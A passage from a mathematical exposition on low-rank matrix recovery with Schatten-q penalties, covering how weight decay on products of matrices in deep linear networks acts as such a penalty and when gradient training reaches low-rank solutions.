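This is the null space condition, and Yue and So use their perturbation inequality to prove that it guarantees recovery of X₀. Any other matrix that fits the measurements is X₀ + Z for some nonzero Z that the measurements map to zero. By the inequality, its penalty is at least the sum of |σᵢ(X₀)^q − σᵢ(Z)^q|, which is at least the penalty of X₀, minus the first r terms σᵢ(Z)^q, plus the rest. The condition makes the rest larger than the first r terms, so the penalty of X₀ + Z exceeds that of X₀. The condition is also necessary. Suppose some Z violates it, and write Z = A + B, where A keeps the r largest singular values of Z and B keeps the others. Then −A and B have the same measurements because they differ by Z, and −A, which has rank at most r, has a penalty at least as large as B's.

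The condition becomes easier to satisfy as q falls. Suppose it holds at q = 1, and divide all the singular values of Z by σᵣ(Z). The first r are then at least 1 and the rest at most 1. Raising them to a power below 1 can only shrink the first group and enlarge the second, so the inequality still holds. For example, if Z has singular values 5, 2 and 2, the condition for r = 1 fails at q = 1, since 5 > 4, but holds at q = 1/2, since 2.24 < 2.83. *Performance Guarantees for Schatten-p Quasi-Norm Minimization in Recovery of Low-Rank Matrices* (Malek-Mohammadi, Babaie-Zadeh and Skoglund, 2014) states this in terms of rank: the largest rank recoverable with a given A is at least as high for q < 1 as for the nuclear norm.

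It follows that any restricted isometry threshold that works for the nuclear norm also works for every smaller q. The extra benefit is for measurements that distort low-rank matrices more. With squared norms in the definition, Yue and So show that

q < 1.0873 × (1 − δ₂ᵣ)

is enough. So δ₂ᵣ = 0.5 allows any q up to 0.54, and δ₂ᵣ = 0.9 any q up to about 0.11. For every δ₂ᵣ below 1 some q works, and δ₂ᵣ < 1 is the condition under which X₀ was the unique solution of the rank problem in the first place. Malek-Mohammadi and colleagues get a similar result from δ₂ᵣ₊₂. For rank 5, their threshold is close to 1 once q is about 0.05.

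Most of these results come from the older theory of sparse vectors. *A Simplified Approach to Recovery Conditions for Low Rank Matrices* (2011) had already extended that theory to matrices, but a condition that guaranteed recovery of vectors with 2r nonzero entries guaranteed recovery only of matrices of rank r. The perturbation inequality removes this factor of 2.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang proved recovery with noise of bounded length under a condition called restricted uniform boundedness, according to *Matrix Recovery from Rank-One Projection Measurements via Nonconvex Minimization* (2018). The condition allows A to stretch low-rank matrices by any factor between C₁ and C₂, and limits only the ratio C₂/C₁. The 2018 paper extends the approach to symmetric matrices and measurements of the form xᵀXx. When the size of A(X) is measured with the same exponent q, the paper's condition allows a ratio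 of up to k^(1−q/2) over matrices of rank (k + 1)r. With k = 4, the limit is 2 for the nuclear norm and approaches 4 as q falls to zero.

### Noisy measurements

With noise, X₀ no longer fits b exactly, and a penalty with λ above zero makes sense again. Rohde and Tsybakov (2009), in *Estimation of high-dimensional low-rank matrices*, study the minimiser of

(1/N)‖A(X) − b‖² + λ(σ₁(X)^q + σ₂(X)^q + ...)

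and bound its average squared error in predicting the noiseless measurements. Here A is not rescaled by 1/√N. Let d be the larger of m and n. If A/√N satisfies restricted isometry with small enough constants, the error is of order rd/N for every q up to 1, so lowering q does not improve the rate at all.

Without restricted isometry, the bound on prediction error depends on q. If the noise is Gaussian and (1/N)‖A(X)‖² is at most a constant times ‖X‖², the error is at most a constant times the Schatten-q penalty of X₀ times (d/N)^(1−q/2). Halving this bound takes four times as many measurements at q = 1, but only about twice as many near q = 0. Setting q = 1/log(N/d), which is about 0.22 when N is 100 times d, gives an error of order (rd/N) log(N/d), provided the largest singular value is at most some fixed power of N/d. This is the best theoretical case I know of for a small q, but it only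 covers prediction error, and X can predict the measurements well while being far from X₀.

Rohde and Tsybakov call these estimators "mainly of theoretical value" because available methods find only a local minimum when q is below 1. The exact recovery theorems have the same limitation, since they describe the global minimum of a problem that is NP-hard in general. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, found few algorithms for this problem. The ones they name solve an easier weighted problem repeatedly, with weights that depend on the current solution. Yue and So note that in experiments such methods generally recover matrices better than the nuclear norm does, and *Low-rank matrix recovery via nonconvex optimization methods* (2024) still describes the theory as lagging behind the experiments.

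### A completion that fails

The smallest interesting case is a 2 by 2 matrix with one missing entry:

rows (1/4, 1) and (1, x).

The determinant is x/4 − 1, so the matrix has rank one only at x = 4. Three entries are known, and a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one has three degrees of freedom.

The nuclear norm is √(4 + (x − 1/4)²) for x up to 4, and x + 1/4 beyond that. Its minimum is therefore at x = 1/4, where the singular values are 1.25 and 0.75 and the norm is 2. The rank-one completion, at x = 4, has a norm of 4.25, more than twice the minimum, so minimising the nuclear norm does not return it.

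Lowering q helps eventually:

| q | Best rank-two completion | Its penalty | Penalty at x = 4 (rank one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| 1/2 | x ≈ 0.84 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| 2/5 | x ≈ 1.3 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

The rank-one completion becomes the global minimum once q falls to about 0.47. But at q = 2/5 the rank-two completion at x ≈ 1.3 is still a local minimum, because the penalty rises from 1.95 there to 1.97 at x ≈ 2.9 before falling to 1.78 at the rank-one completion. An algorithm that starts at x = 0 and moves downhill in small steps therefore stops at the rank-two completion.

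This matrix is difficult to recover because its coherence is high. At x = 4, its one nonzero singular value has singular vectors proportional to (1, 4), so the coherence is 2 × 16/17 ≈ 1.88, close to the maximum of 2 for n = 2 and r = 1. The missing entry is larger than the three known entries combined. If the known corner entry were 1 or more instead of 1/4, the missing entry would be at most 1, and minimising the nuclear norm would recover it.

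No single q is small enough to guarantee the lowest-rank matrix in every such case. The nonzero matrices that A maps to zero have one nonzero entry, x, in the bottom-right corner, so their singular values are |x| and 0. The null space condition would therefore require |x|^q < 0, which is false for every q. If 1/6 replaces 1/4, the matrix has rank one only when x = 6. At q = 2/5 the penalty is 2.07 for x = 6 but 1.99 for x = 1/6, so the minimiser again has rank two.

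### What does not carry over to neural networks

A single linear layer is the neural network closest to this setting. Suppose its weight matrix W must satisfy WX = Y, where the columns of X are training inputs and those of Y are the desired outputs. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to every input. For any nonzero u, the matrix uvᵀ then has rank one and maps every input to zero, so restricted isometry fails. Rohde and Tsybakov make the same point about fitting many regressions at once.

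Restricted isometry is sufficient but not necessary, and its failure is harmless here. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the inputs. If W fits the data, then so does WP, and multiplying by a projection never increases a singular value. So for every q > 0, including plain weight decay at q = 2, the minimiser is the only W that fits the data and maps every direction orthogonal to that span to zero. If the inputs are linearly independent, its rank equals the rank of Y, which is the lowest possible for any W that fits the data.

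Noise in the desired outputs normally gives Y full rank, and then every exact fit has high rank whatever the penalty. The recovery theorems assume that a low-rank matrix X₀ produced the measurements, but a network's training data may not have come from such a matrix.

Minimising the nuclear norm can still recover X₀ approximately when X₀ is only close to low rank. Lee and Bresler (2009), in *Guaranteed Minimum Rank Approximation from Linear Observations by Nuclear Norm Minimization*, minimise it subject to ‖A(X) − b‖ ≤ ε, where ε bounds the noise. If the restricted isometry constant δ₃ᵣ, defined with squared norms, is 0.1, the Frobenius error is at most about 5.1 times the distance from X₀ to the nearest matrix of rank r, plus 8.3ε. This bound does not limit the rank of the solution, which may be full.

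The other obstacle is that training a network usually doesn't fit its weights to a fixed set of linear measurements. In a two-layer network, the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which change during training, so A changes too. The first layer's weights affect the output only through a nonlinear function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, doesn't require the outputs to equal given numbers. A deep linear network has no activation functions, so its output is linear in the end-to-end matrix, the product of all its weight matrices. With squared error, the recovery theorems can then apply to that product if training minimises a Schatten penalty on it.

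## Why does weight decay on a product of matrices act as a Schatten penalty on the product?

On a single matrix, weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor and sets none of them to zero. It acts differently on the factors of a product. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b, so its overall weight is w = ab, and the penalty is ½(a² + b²). For w = 4, the penalty is 8.5 if a = 4 and b = 1, but 4 if a = b = 2. Factors of equal magnitude always give the smallest penalty, which is |w|.

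The penalty is quadratic in a and b, but the smallest penalty for a given w has a slope of 1 just above w = 0, where a quadratic in w would have a slope of 0. A positive slope at zero allowed the nuclear norm to remove small singular values. The same happens with matrices, for each singular value separately.

### Two factors

For any matrix W,

‖W‖⁎ = the minimum of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with ABᵀ = W,

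provided that A and B may have at least as many columns as the rank of W. Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola (2004), in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization*, stated this identity without proof. They wanted to predict missing film ratings, and suggested limiting the norms of the two factors instead of their number of columns. With a convex loss, the resulting problem is convex in W, whereas fitting a matrix of limited rank is not.

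To prove it, write W = USVᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values, so that the columns of U and V are orthonormal. Then S = UᵀWV, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries of S:

‖W‖⁎ = tr(UᵀABᵀV) = ⟨UᵀA, VᵀB⟩.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖UᵀA‖ × ‖VᵀB‖. Multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a Frobenius norm, so it is also at most ‖A‖ × ‖B‖. Finally, the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares (the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality), so

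‖W‖⁎ ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

For any factorisation W = ABᵀ, the weight decay penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), in Frobenius norms, is at least the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values σ₁ + σ₂ + ... If W has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then A = U√S and B = V√S reach this minimum, because ABᵀ = USVᵀ and each factor has a squared Frobenius norm of σ₁ + σ₂ + ...

The factorisations of W that minimise ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² are exactly the balanced ones, those with AᵀA = BᵀB. If all the inequalities above are equalities, then UᵀA = VᵀB, and multiplying by Uᵀ and Vᵀ does not reduce the norms of A and B, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Conversely, if AᵀA = BᵀB, then WWᵀ = ABᵀBAᵀ = (AAᵀ)². The singular values of W are then the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, which add up to ‖A‖².

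Now take any loss f that depends on A and B only through their product, and minimise

f(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

We can choose W first and then the factors of W with the smallest penalty, so the minimum equals that of f(W) + λ‖W‖⁎. With f(W) = ‖M − W‖², the best product is M with its singular values soft-thresholded by λ/2. In LoRA, the correction to a weight matrix is a product of two factors, so a squared penalty on the factors acts as a nuclear norm penalty on the correction.

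If the two factors have penalties of different strengths, the lowest value of ½(α‖A‖² + β‖B‖²) for a given W is √(αβ) ‖W‖⁎, which follows from applying the identity to √α A and √β B. Both factors need weight decay, because if β is zero, making A tiny and B huge brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for any W.

These results apply to the minimum of the objective. Training may not reach that minimum, particularly because the objective is not convex in A and B even when it is convex in W.

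### L factors

Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, study the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can express a given function, its representation cost. For a deep linear network with L layers, whose end-to-end matrix is W = W_L ⋯ W₁, they find

min (‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²) = L(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + ...),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Apart from the factor of L, this is the Schatten-q penalty with q = 2/L. One layer gives the squared Frobenius norm and two give twice the nuclear norm. From three layers on, q is below 1 and the penalty on W is no longer convex.

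Kamber and Parhi prove the formula in full. The proof needs one classical fact about products: for every k, the product of the k largest singular values of W is at most the product of the k largest singular values of all the factors. It follows that, for any positive power p,

Σᵢ σᵢ(W)^p ≤ Σᵢ σᵢ(W₁)^p × ... × σᵢ(W_L)^p.

Set p = 2/L. Each term on the right is then the geometric mean of the L numbers σᵢ(W₁)², ..., σᵢ(W_L)², so it is at most their average. Adding up over i gives

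Σᵢ σᵢ(W)^(2/L) ≤ (‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²)/L,

which is the lower bound on the cost. (Kamber and Parhi use Hölder's inequality here. Averaging one singular value at a time is a little shorter.) To reach the bound, give every factor an equal share of the singular values: W_L = US^(1/L), W₁ = S^(1/L)Vᵀ, and S^(1/L) for every factor in between.

With squared error, every minimiser of the penalised problem is balanced in the same sense as before, so its factors all have the same nonzero singular values. Each factor's squared Frobenius norm therefore equals the Schatten-2/L penalty on the product.

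Kamber and Parhi conclude that minimising

‖M − W_L ⋯ W₁‖² + (λ/L)(‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²)

gives the same end-to-end matrices as minimising ‖M − W‖² + λ(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + ...). The thresholds worked out earlier for q = 2/3 and q = 1/2 are therefore the thresholds for products of three and four matrices.

Note the λ/L. In practice, people usually set one weight decay strength and apply it to every matrix, so λ goes up with the number of factors. Suppose the objective is

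‖M − W_L ⋯ W₁‖² + ½(‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²),

which means λ = L/2. The best product then loses every singular value of M below 0.5 for two factors, 1.19 for three, 1.50 for four and 1.89 for six. For many factors the threshold grows roughly like √(L/2). Adding a factor without changing the weight decay thus lowers q and also strengthens the penalty, and an experiment that varies only the depth can't separate the two.

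### Why more factors favour lower rank

Suppose W has singular values 8 and 1 and is a product of three factors. The sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is smallest when each factor has singular values 2 and 1. Each squared norm is then 4 + 1 = 5, so the total is 15. Putting all of W into one factor and making the other two the 2 by 2 identity gives a total of 65 + 2 + 2 = 69.

The table gives the cost per layer (the total divided by L) for several depths. The last column is for a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm as W, so its only nonzero singular value is √65 ≈ 8.06.

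| L | q | Singular values of each factor | Total cost | Cost per layer | Cost per layer at rank one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 and 1 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.83 and 1 | 18 | 9 | 8.06 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 and 1 | 15 | 5 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1.41 and 1 | 18 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 and 1 | ∞ | 2 | 1 |

With one layer, the penalty is the same for both matrices. With six layers, it is about 1.5 times as large for the rank-two matrix, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of layers grows. The singular value of 1 contributes 1/65 of the penalty on W with one layer and a third with six. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) defines the representation cost as this average over layers, so its limit for a matrix is exactly the rank.

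Depth can change which matrix fits the data with the smallest penalty. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix fits the data whenever both its diagonal entries equal 1. The identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1, so its penalty is 2 per layer at any depth. The all-ones matrix has a single nonzero singular value of 2, so its penalty per layer is 2^(2/L), which is 4 for one layer, 2 for two layers and 1.59 for three.

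With one layer, the identity therefore has the lower penalty, even though it has full rank. With two layers, the identity, the all-ones matrix and every symmetric matrix in between have the same penalty, because they all have a nuclear norm of 2. With three or more layers, the all-ones matrix has a lower penalty than the identity and is a global minimiser. The only other global minimiser is the same matrix with −1 in both off-diagonal positions.

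### What a narrow hidden layer adds

The formula for the representation cost holds for every m by n matrix if each hidden layer has a width of at least min(m, n). For a particular W, widths of at least its rank are enough, because the factors that minimise the weight decay penalty need only one dimension per nonzero singular value.

A hidden layer of width d < min(m, n) limits the rank of the product to d. The penalty on matrices of rank at most d is unchanged. Balzano and colleagues show that the global minimisers of the factored problem and the problem in W still correspond, as long as the latter includes the constraint rank(W) ≤ d.

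For example, suppose M has singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and we minimise ‖M − ABᵀ‖² + ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). If A and B have at least three columns, the product has singular values 2.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and the penalty alone determines its rank. If they have only two columns, the product keeps only 2.5 and 0.7.

When each squared Frobenius norm has a coefficient of ½, the Schatten penalty on the product of L factors has a coefficient of L/2. The survey by Balzano and colleagues gives 2/L, which is correct only for two factors, so anyone taking λ from it should check this constant.

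### Other norms on the factors

Weight decay on a product can only give q = 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Other penalties on the factors fill the gaps. Shang and colleagues prove that if A has a Schatten-q₁ penalty and B a Schatten-q₂ penalty, the product has a Schatten-q penalty with

1/q = 1/q₁ + 1/q₂.

More precisely, the Schatten-q penalty of W is the minimum, over all factorisations W = ABᵀ, of

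(q/q₁) × (Schatten-q₁ penalty of A) + (q/q₂) × (Schatten-q₂ penalty of B).

Two Frobenius norms give 1/q = 1/2 + 1/2, so q = 1, which is the nuclear norm again. Two nuclear norms give q = 1/2, and a nuclear norm with a Frobenius norm gives q = 2/3.

The best factors are no longer balanced when q₁ and q₂ differ. For the earlier matrix with singular values 8 and 1, suppose the penalty is a nuclear norm on A and a squared Frobenius norm on B. The weighted sum is smallest when A has singular values 8^(2/3) = 4 and 1, and B has singular values 8^(1/3) = 2 and 1. The nuclear norm of A and the squared Frobenius norm of B are then both 5, so the weighted sum is (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 5 = 5. Three factors with plain weight decay had the same penalty per layer, because q is 2/3 in both cases.

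*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) states that, for L factors, 1/q is the sum of the 1/qᵢ. With a Frobenius norm on every factor, each qᵢ is 2, so the sum is L/2, which recovers q = 2/L.

Shang and colleagues wanted faster algorithms that handle only thin factors and never decompose the whole matrix. They also show that the Schatten-q penalty for any q below 1 can be obtained from norms that are convex in each factor separately. This takes k = ⌊1/q⌋ + 1 factors, each with a Schatten-kq norm. For example, q = 0.8 takes two factors with Schatten-1.6 norms, and q = 0.3 takes four factors with Schatten-1.2 norms. The problem is still non-convex in all the factors jointly.

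### Very deep products

Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands the cost of a deep linear network for large L. Since σ^(2/L) is the exponential of (2/L) log σ,

σ^(2/L) = 1 + (2/L) log σ + (2/L²)(log σ)² + ...

Multiplying by L and adding up over the nonzero singular values gives

L × rank + 2 log(σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σᵣ) + (2/L)((log σ₁)² + ... + (log σᵣ)²) + ...

For singular values 8 and 1, this is 2L + 4.16 + 8.65/L. At L = 20 it comes to 44.59, and the exact cost is 44.62.

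The depth L sets the balance between the rank and the logarithm, and the rank dominates when L is large. But the rank has zero gradient almost everywhere and doesn't distinguish between matrices of the same rank. The logarithm provides a gradient and favours some of these matrices over others. Jacot interprets the sum of the two terms as a penalty that first minimises the rank and then, among solutions of equal rank, picks the one with the smallest product of nonzero singular values.

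For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with ones on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries a and 1/a has rank one, so the rank term is the same for a = 1 and a = 1,000. For positive a, the nonzero singular value is a + 1/a. The logarithm of this value is smallest at a = 1, which gives the all-ones matrix.

Singular values of 1,000 and 0.008 have the same product as 8 and 1, so the first two terms don't distinguish these matrices either. The 1/L term does, because it is 142/L for the first matrix and 8.65/L for the second. Jacot notes that this term bounds the largest singular value, which neither the rank nor the logarithm can do.

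The expansion fails for very small singular values. With L = 6, the exact penalty on a singular value of one millionth is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, but the first two terms give 6 − 27.6 = −21.6. These terms are useful only when |log σ| is well below L/2. Trained matrices have many tiny singular values, so the exact formula is safer for networks of ordinary depth.

### Diagonal, convolutional and residual networks

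So far every layer has been fully connected. Dai and colleagues also work out what weight decay penalises in other linear networks:

| Linear network with L layers | What weight decay penalises |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | Singular values of W, each to the power 2/L |
| Diagonal | Lengths of the columns of W, each to the power 2/L |
| Convolutional | Lengths of the columns of W after a Fourier transform, each to the power 2/L |
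| Residual | Something between the penalties of its shallowest and deepest branches |

In the diagonal network, every layer but the last multiplies each input by its own number, and the last layer is fully connected. Column i of W holds all the weights on input i, so the penalty favours using few inputs. In the convolutional network, every layer but the last applies a circular filter as wide as the input. Such a filter multiplies each frequency by its own number, so the penalty favours using few frequencies.

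Two functions of four inputs make the difference concrete. One copies the first input, and the other returns half the sum of all four. Both have weight vectors of length 1. With three layers, their total costs are:

| Network | Copy one input | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 | 3 |
| Diagonal | 3 | 7.56 |
| Convolutional | 7.56 | 3 |

All three networks can express the same linear functions, but they differ in the smallest sum of squared weights needed to express each one. A diagonal network can favour higher rank. With three layers, it needs a sum of 6 for the 2 by 2 identity, which has rank 2, and 7.56 for the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1. A fully connected network needs 6 and 4.76. Whether weight decay on a deep linear network favours low rank therefore depends on how the layers are connected.

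The residual networks that Dai and colleagues study add several products of different lengths to form W. The penalty on W approaches that of the shallowest branch alone when W is small enough, and that of the deepest when W is large enough. For example, suppose a single number w is the sum of a branch with one weight and a separate branch with three. The penalty is w² using only the short branch and 3w^(2/3) using only the long one. For w = 0.1 these are 0.01 and 0.65, so the short branch has the smaller penalty. For w = 100 they are 10,000 and 65, and the long branch produces nearly all of w. When there is a one-layer branch, weight decay therefore acts on small matrices like a squared Frobenius penalty and does not tend to remove their small singular values.

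Residual networks in practice mostly have a fixed identity connection around each block, which has no weights and so adds nothing to the penalty. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) analyses a linear version with infinitely many blocks, an embedding matrix before them and an unembedding matrix after them. The resulting penalty on the product lies between the nuclear norm and the rank, depending on how heavily weights in the blocks are penalised relative to those in the two outer matrices. If the blocks are penalised very heavily, they stay close to the identity, so the network is effectively a product of two matrices and the penalty is the nuclear norm. If they are penalised lightly, they can amplify a weak signal while adding little to the penalty, so the size of a nonzero singular value hardly matters and the penalty depends mostly on how many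 there are.

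## Does gradient training with weight decay reach the low-rank solution?

Weight decay on the factors of a matrix product has the same minimum as a Schatten penalty on the product, but gradient descent may not find that minimum because the objective is not convex in the factors. This non-convexity is not a problem with two factors, but with three or more, training can stop at solutions of several different ranks.

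### Stationary points with two factors

Take the objective

f(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where f is any differentiable loss, and write G for minus the gradient of f with respect to the product W = ABᵀ. At a stationary point the gradient of the whole objective is zero, which means

λA = GB and λB = GᵀA.

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. The second equation gives AᵀG = λBᵀ, so AᵀA = BᵀB. Kobayashi and colleagues use this argument to show that the factors are balanced at every stationary point, including saddle points. At these points, the weight decay penalty equals λ times the nuclear norm of W.

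They also prove that (A, B) is a local minimum if and only if the factors are balanced and W is a local minimum of f(W) + λ‖W‖⁎ among matrices of rank at most r, the highest rank that the widths of A and B allow. The "if" direction holds because the factored objective is never below the nuclear norm objective and the two are equal at balanced factors. For the "only if" direction, suppose some W′ close to W had a lower nuclear norm objective. Splitting W′ into balanced factors close to A and B would then lower the factored objective too, so (A, B) would not be a local minimum.

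If f is convex and the factors are wide enough for W to have any rank, the nuclear norm problem is convex, so every local minimum of the factored objective is global. Wang and Jacot (2023) note in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* that the only other critical points are strict saddles. At a strict saddle the objective curves downwards in at least one direction, and gradient descent from a random start avoids such points with probability 1. So in this case training reaches the minimum of the nuclear norm problem. When f is not convex in W, training may still stop at a poor local minimum, but the factorisation did not create it.

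### How fast the factors balance

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. For the objective above it follows

dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB.

Differentiating AᵀA gives AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λAᵀA, and differentiating BᵀB gives the same two terms in G, followed by −2λBᵀB. The loss therefore cancels from the difference:

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB).

The imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) for any loss and any data. Without weight decay it never changes.

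Kobayashi and colleagues then bound the gap between the weight decay penalty and the nuclear norm:

|½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) − ‖ABᵀ‖⁎| ≤ √(‖AᵀA − BᵀB‖⁎) × ½(‖A‖⁎ + ‖B‖⁎).

If the norms of A and B stay bounded, the gap shrinks to zero at least as fast as e^(−λt). Under gradient flow, they stay bounded whenever f has a lower bound, as most losses do, because the objective never increases and so the penalty can't exceed a fixed value.

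The gap can close faster than the bound implies. In the earlier example with a = 4 and b = 1, the gap is 4.5 and the imbalance a² − b² is 15. If the imbalance falls a hundredfold while the product ab stays at 4, the gap falls to about 0.0007.

In plain gradient descent with a small learning rate γ, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2γλ. At γ = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the values quoted earlier for OLMo-2, the imbalance would halve roughly every 8,700 steps. With noisy gradients, momentum and decoupled weight decay, Kobayashi and colleagues prove exponential decay only down to a floor that depends on the size of the gradients and the noise. AdamW has no such guarantee, although they also saw the imbalance shrink in small transformers trained with it.

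The same cancellation occurs for neighbouring factors in a deep linear network. Their imbalance again decays at rate 2λ, but the proven decay rate for the gap to the Schatten-2/L penalty is lower and proportional to 1/L.

A small gap does not imply a low rank. If A and B are both initialised as the identity, the gap is zero from the start, but W has full rank. Balance guarantees only that training now lowers the nuclear norm objective. To see when the rank falls, one has to track the singular values.

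### Singular values during training

From the two flow equations, dW/dt = GBBᵀ + AAᵀG − 2λW. Suppose the factors are balanced, and let x be a singular value of W with singular vectors u and v. Then BBᵀv = xv and AAᵀu = xu, so

dx/dt = 2x(g − λ), with g = uᵀGv.

The number g measures how fast the loss would fall if x increased. The singular value grows if g exceeds λ and shrinks otherwise.

Kobayashi and colleagues work out where this ends for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and the objective

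½‖Y − ABᵀX‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where the columns of X are inputs and those of Y the desired outputs. Let s be a singular value of YXᵀ. If W has the same singular vectors as YXᵀ, then g = s − x, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = 2x(s − λ − x).

For s below λ, the only resting point is x = 0. For s above λ there is another at x = s − λ, and zero becomes unstable as long as the hidden layer has enough units. Training therefore ends at YXᵀ with its singular values soft-thresholded by λ. (The threshold is λ and not λ/2 because of the ½ in front of the squared error.)

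They tested this by running gradient descent on two 5 by 5 factors, with a diagonal target whose entries were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The singular values of the product after 1,000 steps decreased linearly with λ, and each was zero once λ reached the corresponding target value.

The directions that "vanished" never actually reach zero. With λ = 0.5, the direction with s = 0.4 eventually decays like e^(−0.2t) and the one with s = 0.2 like e^(−0.6t), so they take about 35 and 12 units of time to shrink a thousandfold. A direction whose target value exactly equals λ decays only like 1/(2t). Gradient descent on the nuclear norm of a single matrix would instead subtract a roughly constant amount at each step and reach zero in finite time. The two objectives therefore have the same minima but different training paths, and after any finite amount of factored training one still needs a cutoff to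 count the rank.

### Why three factors are different

For L balanced factors, each with the penalty (λ/2)‖Wₗ‖², a singular value x of the product corresponds to w = x^(1/L) in every factor. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = gw^(L−1) − λw, and therefore

dx/dt = L x^(2−2/L) g − Lλx.

With L = 2, both terms are proportional to x, so a singular value grows from any positive size if g exceeds λ. With L ≥ 3, the first term falls faster than the second as x approaches zero, so a small enough singular value shrinks however large g is.

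Weights of size ε change the product, and hence the loss, by order ε^L, while the penalty is of order ε². For L ≥ 3, the penalty is therefore larger than the change in loss near the origin, so weight decay of any strength makes the zero matrix a local minimum. Without the penalty, the origin of a deep linear network with squared error is a saddle and every local minimum is global, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025).

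For a concrete case, go back to the objective

‖M − W₃W₂W₁‖² + (λ/3)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + ‖W₃‖²)

with λ = 1 and a target M with singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The global minimiser keeps the largest as 2.76. But if all three factors start balanced along the singular vectors of M, with a singular value below about 0.11 in that direction, gradient flow takes the direction to zero instead. For the target value of 1.2 the dividing line is at about 0.28. A small initialisation is thus risky when L ≥ 3, because weight decay can remove directions that the data strongly support.

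Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, find every critical point of this kind of problem in closed form. At each one, the factors share their singular vectors and the problem again splits into one equation per singular value. A target value s allows either x = 0 alone, or x = 0 and two positive solutions. In the notation used so far, with q = 2/L and penalty λ/L on each factor, the positive solutions exist when s is above

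((2 − q)/(1 − q)) × (λq(1 − q)/2)^(1/(2−q)).

For three factors and λ = 1 this is 0.770. It is lower than the threshold of 0.877 above which keeping the singular value is globally best, so there are three ranges:

| Target singular value | Local minima for x | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.770 | Zero | Zero |
| 0.770 to 0.877 | Zero and a positive value | Zero |
| Above 0.877 | Zero and a positive value | The positive value |

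Training can err by losing a singular value of 3 or by keeping one of 0.8 that the global minimiser would remove.

Not every combination of these choices is a local minimum. A critical point that uses the smaller of the two positive solutions is a strict saddle, and so is one that keeps a target value while dropping a larger one. Suppose the product keeps the direction for 1.2 and drops the one for 3. Turning its singular vectors slightly towards the dropped direction leaves the penalty unchanged and improves the fit, so the point can't be a minimum. In the example there are nine types of critical point, of which six are strict saddles and three are local minima:

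| Singular values of the product | Rank | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.1 |
| 2.76 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 2.76 and 0.85 | 2 | 3.7 |

Chen and colleagues prove that every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle unless some target singular value equals the existence threshold (0.770 here). In that case, the two positive solutions merge into a saddle with no direction of downward curvature, where gradient descent may get stuck. Otherwise, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum. Under a mild condition on the widths, it also converges exponentially fast once it is close to the minimum.

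Their theorem covers squared error against a fully known target, or equivalently whitened inputs. It allows a different penalty strength λₗ on each factor, in which case only the product of the strengths affects which singular values can remain nonzero. It does not give the probability that training ends at each local minimum. Kamber and Parhi show that, for almost every target, each layer's Frobenius norm does not depend on which global minimiser training reaches.

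### Minima of the wrong rank in matrix completion

With missing entries, the local minima can have a rank that is too high even when the data come from a low-rank matrix. Wang and Jacot study the objective

C(W_L ⋯ W₁) + λ(‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²),

where C is the sum of squared errors on N observed entries, divided by 2N. They prove that its local minima correspond to those of C(W) + λL(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + ...). For small enough λ, every other critical point is a strict saddle or a local maximum.

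For L ≥ 3, this problem has local minima at several ranks. The penalty has infinite slope at zero, so adding a small singular value to the best matrix of rank at most k raises the penalty by more than it can lower the loss C. That makes the matrix a local minimum of the whole problem. If k is the lowest rank that fits the data, a path of local minima leads to a lowest-rank fit as λ tends to zero. Finding such a fit is NP-hard in general, so gradient descent can't be expected to find one every time.

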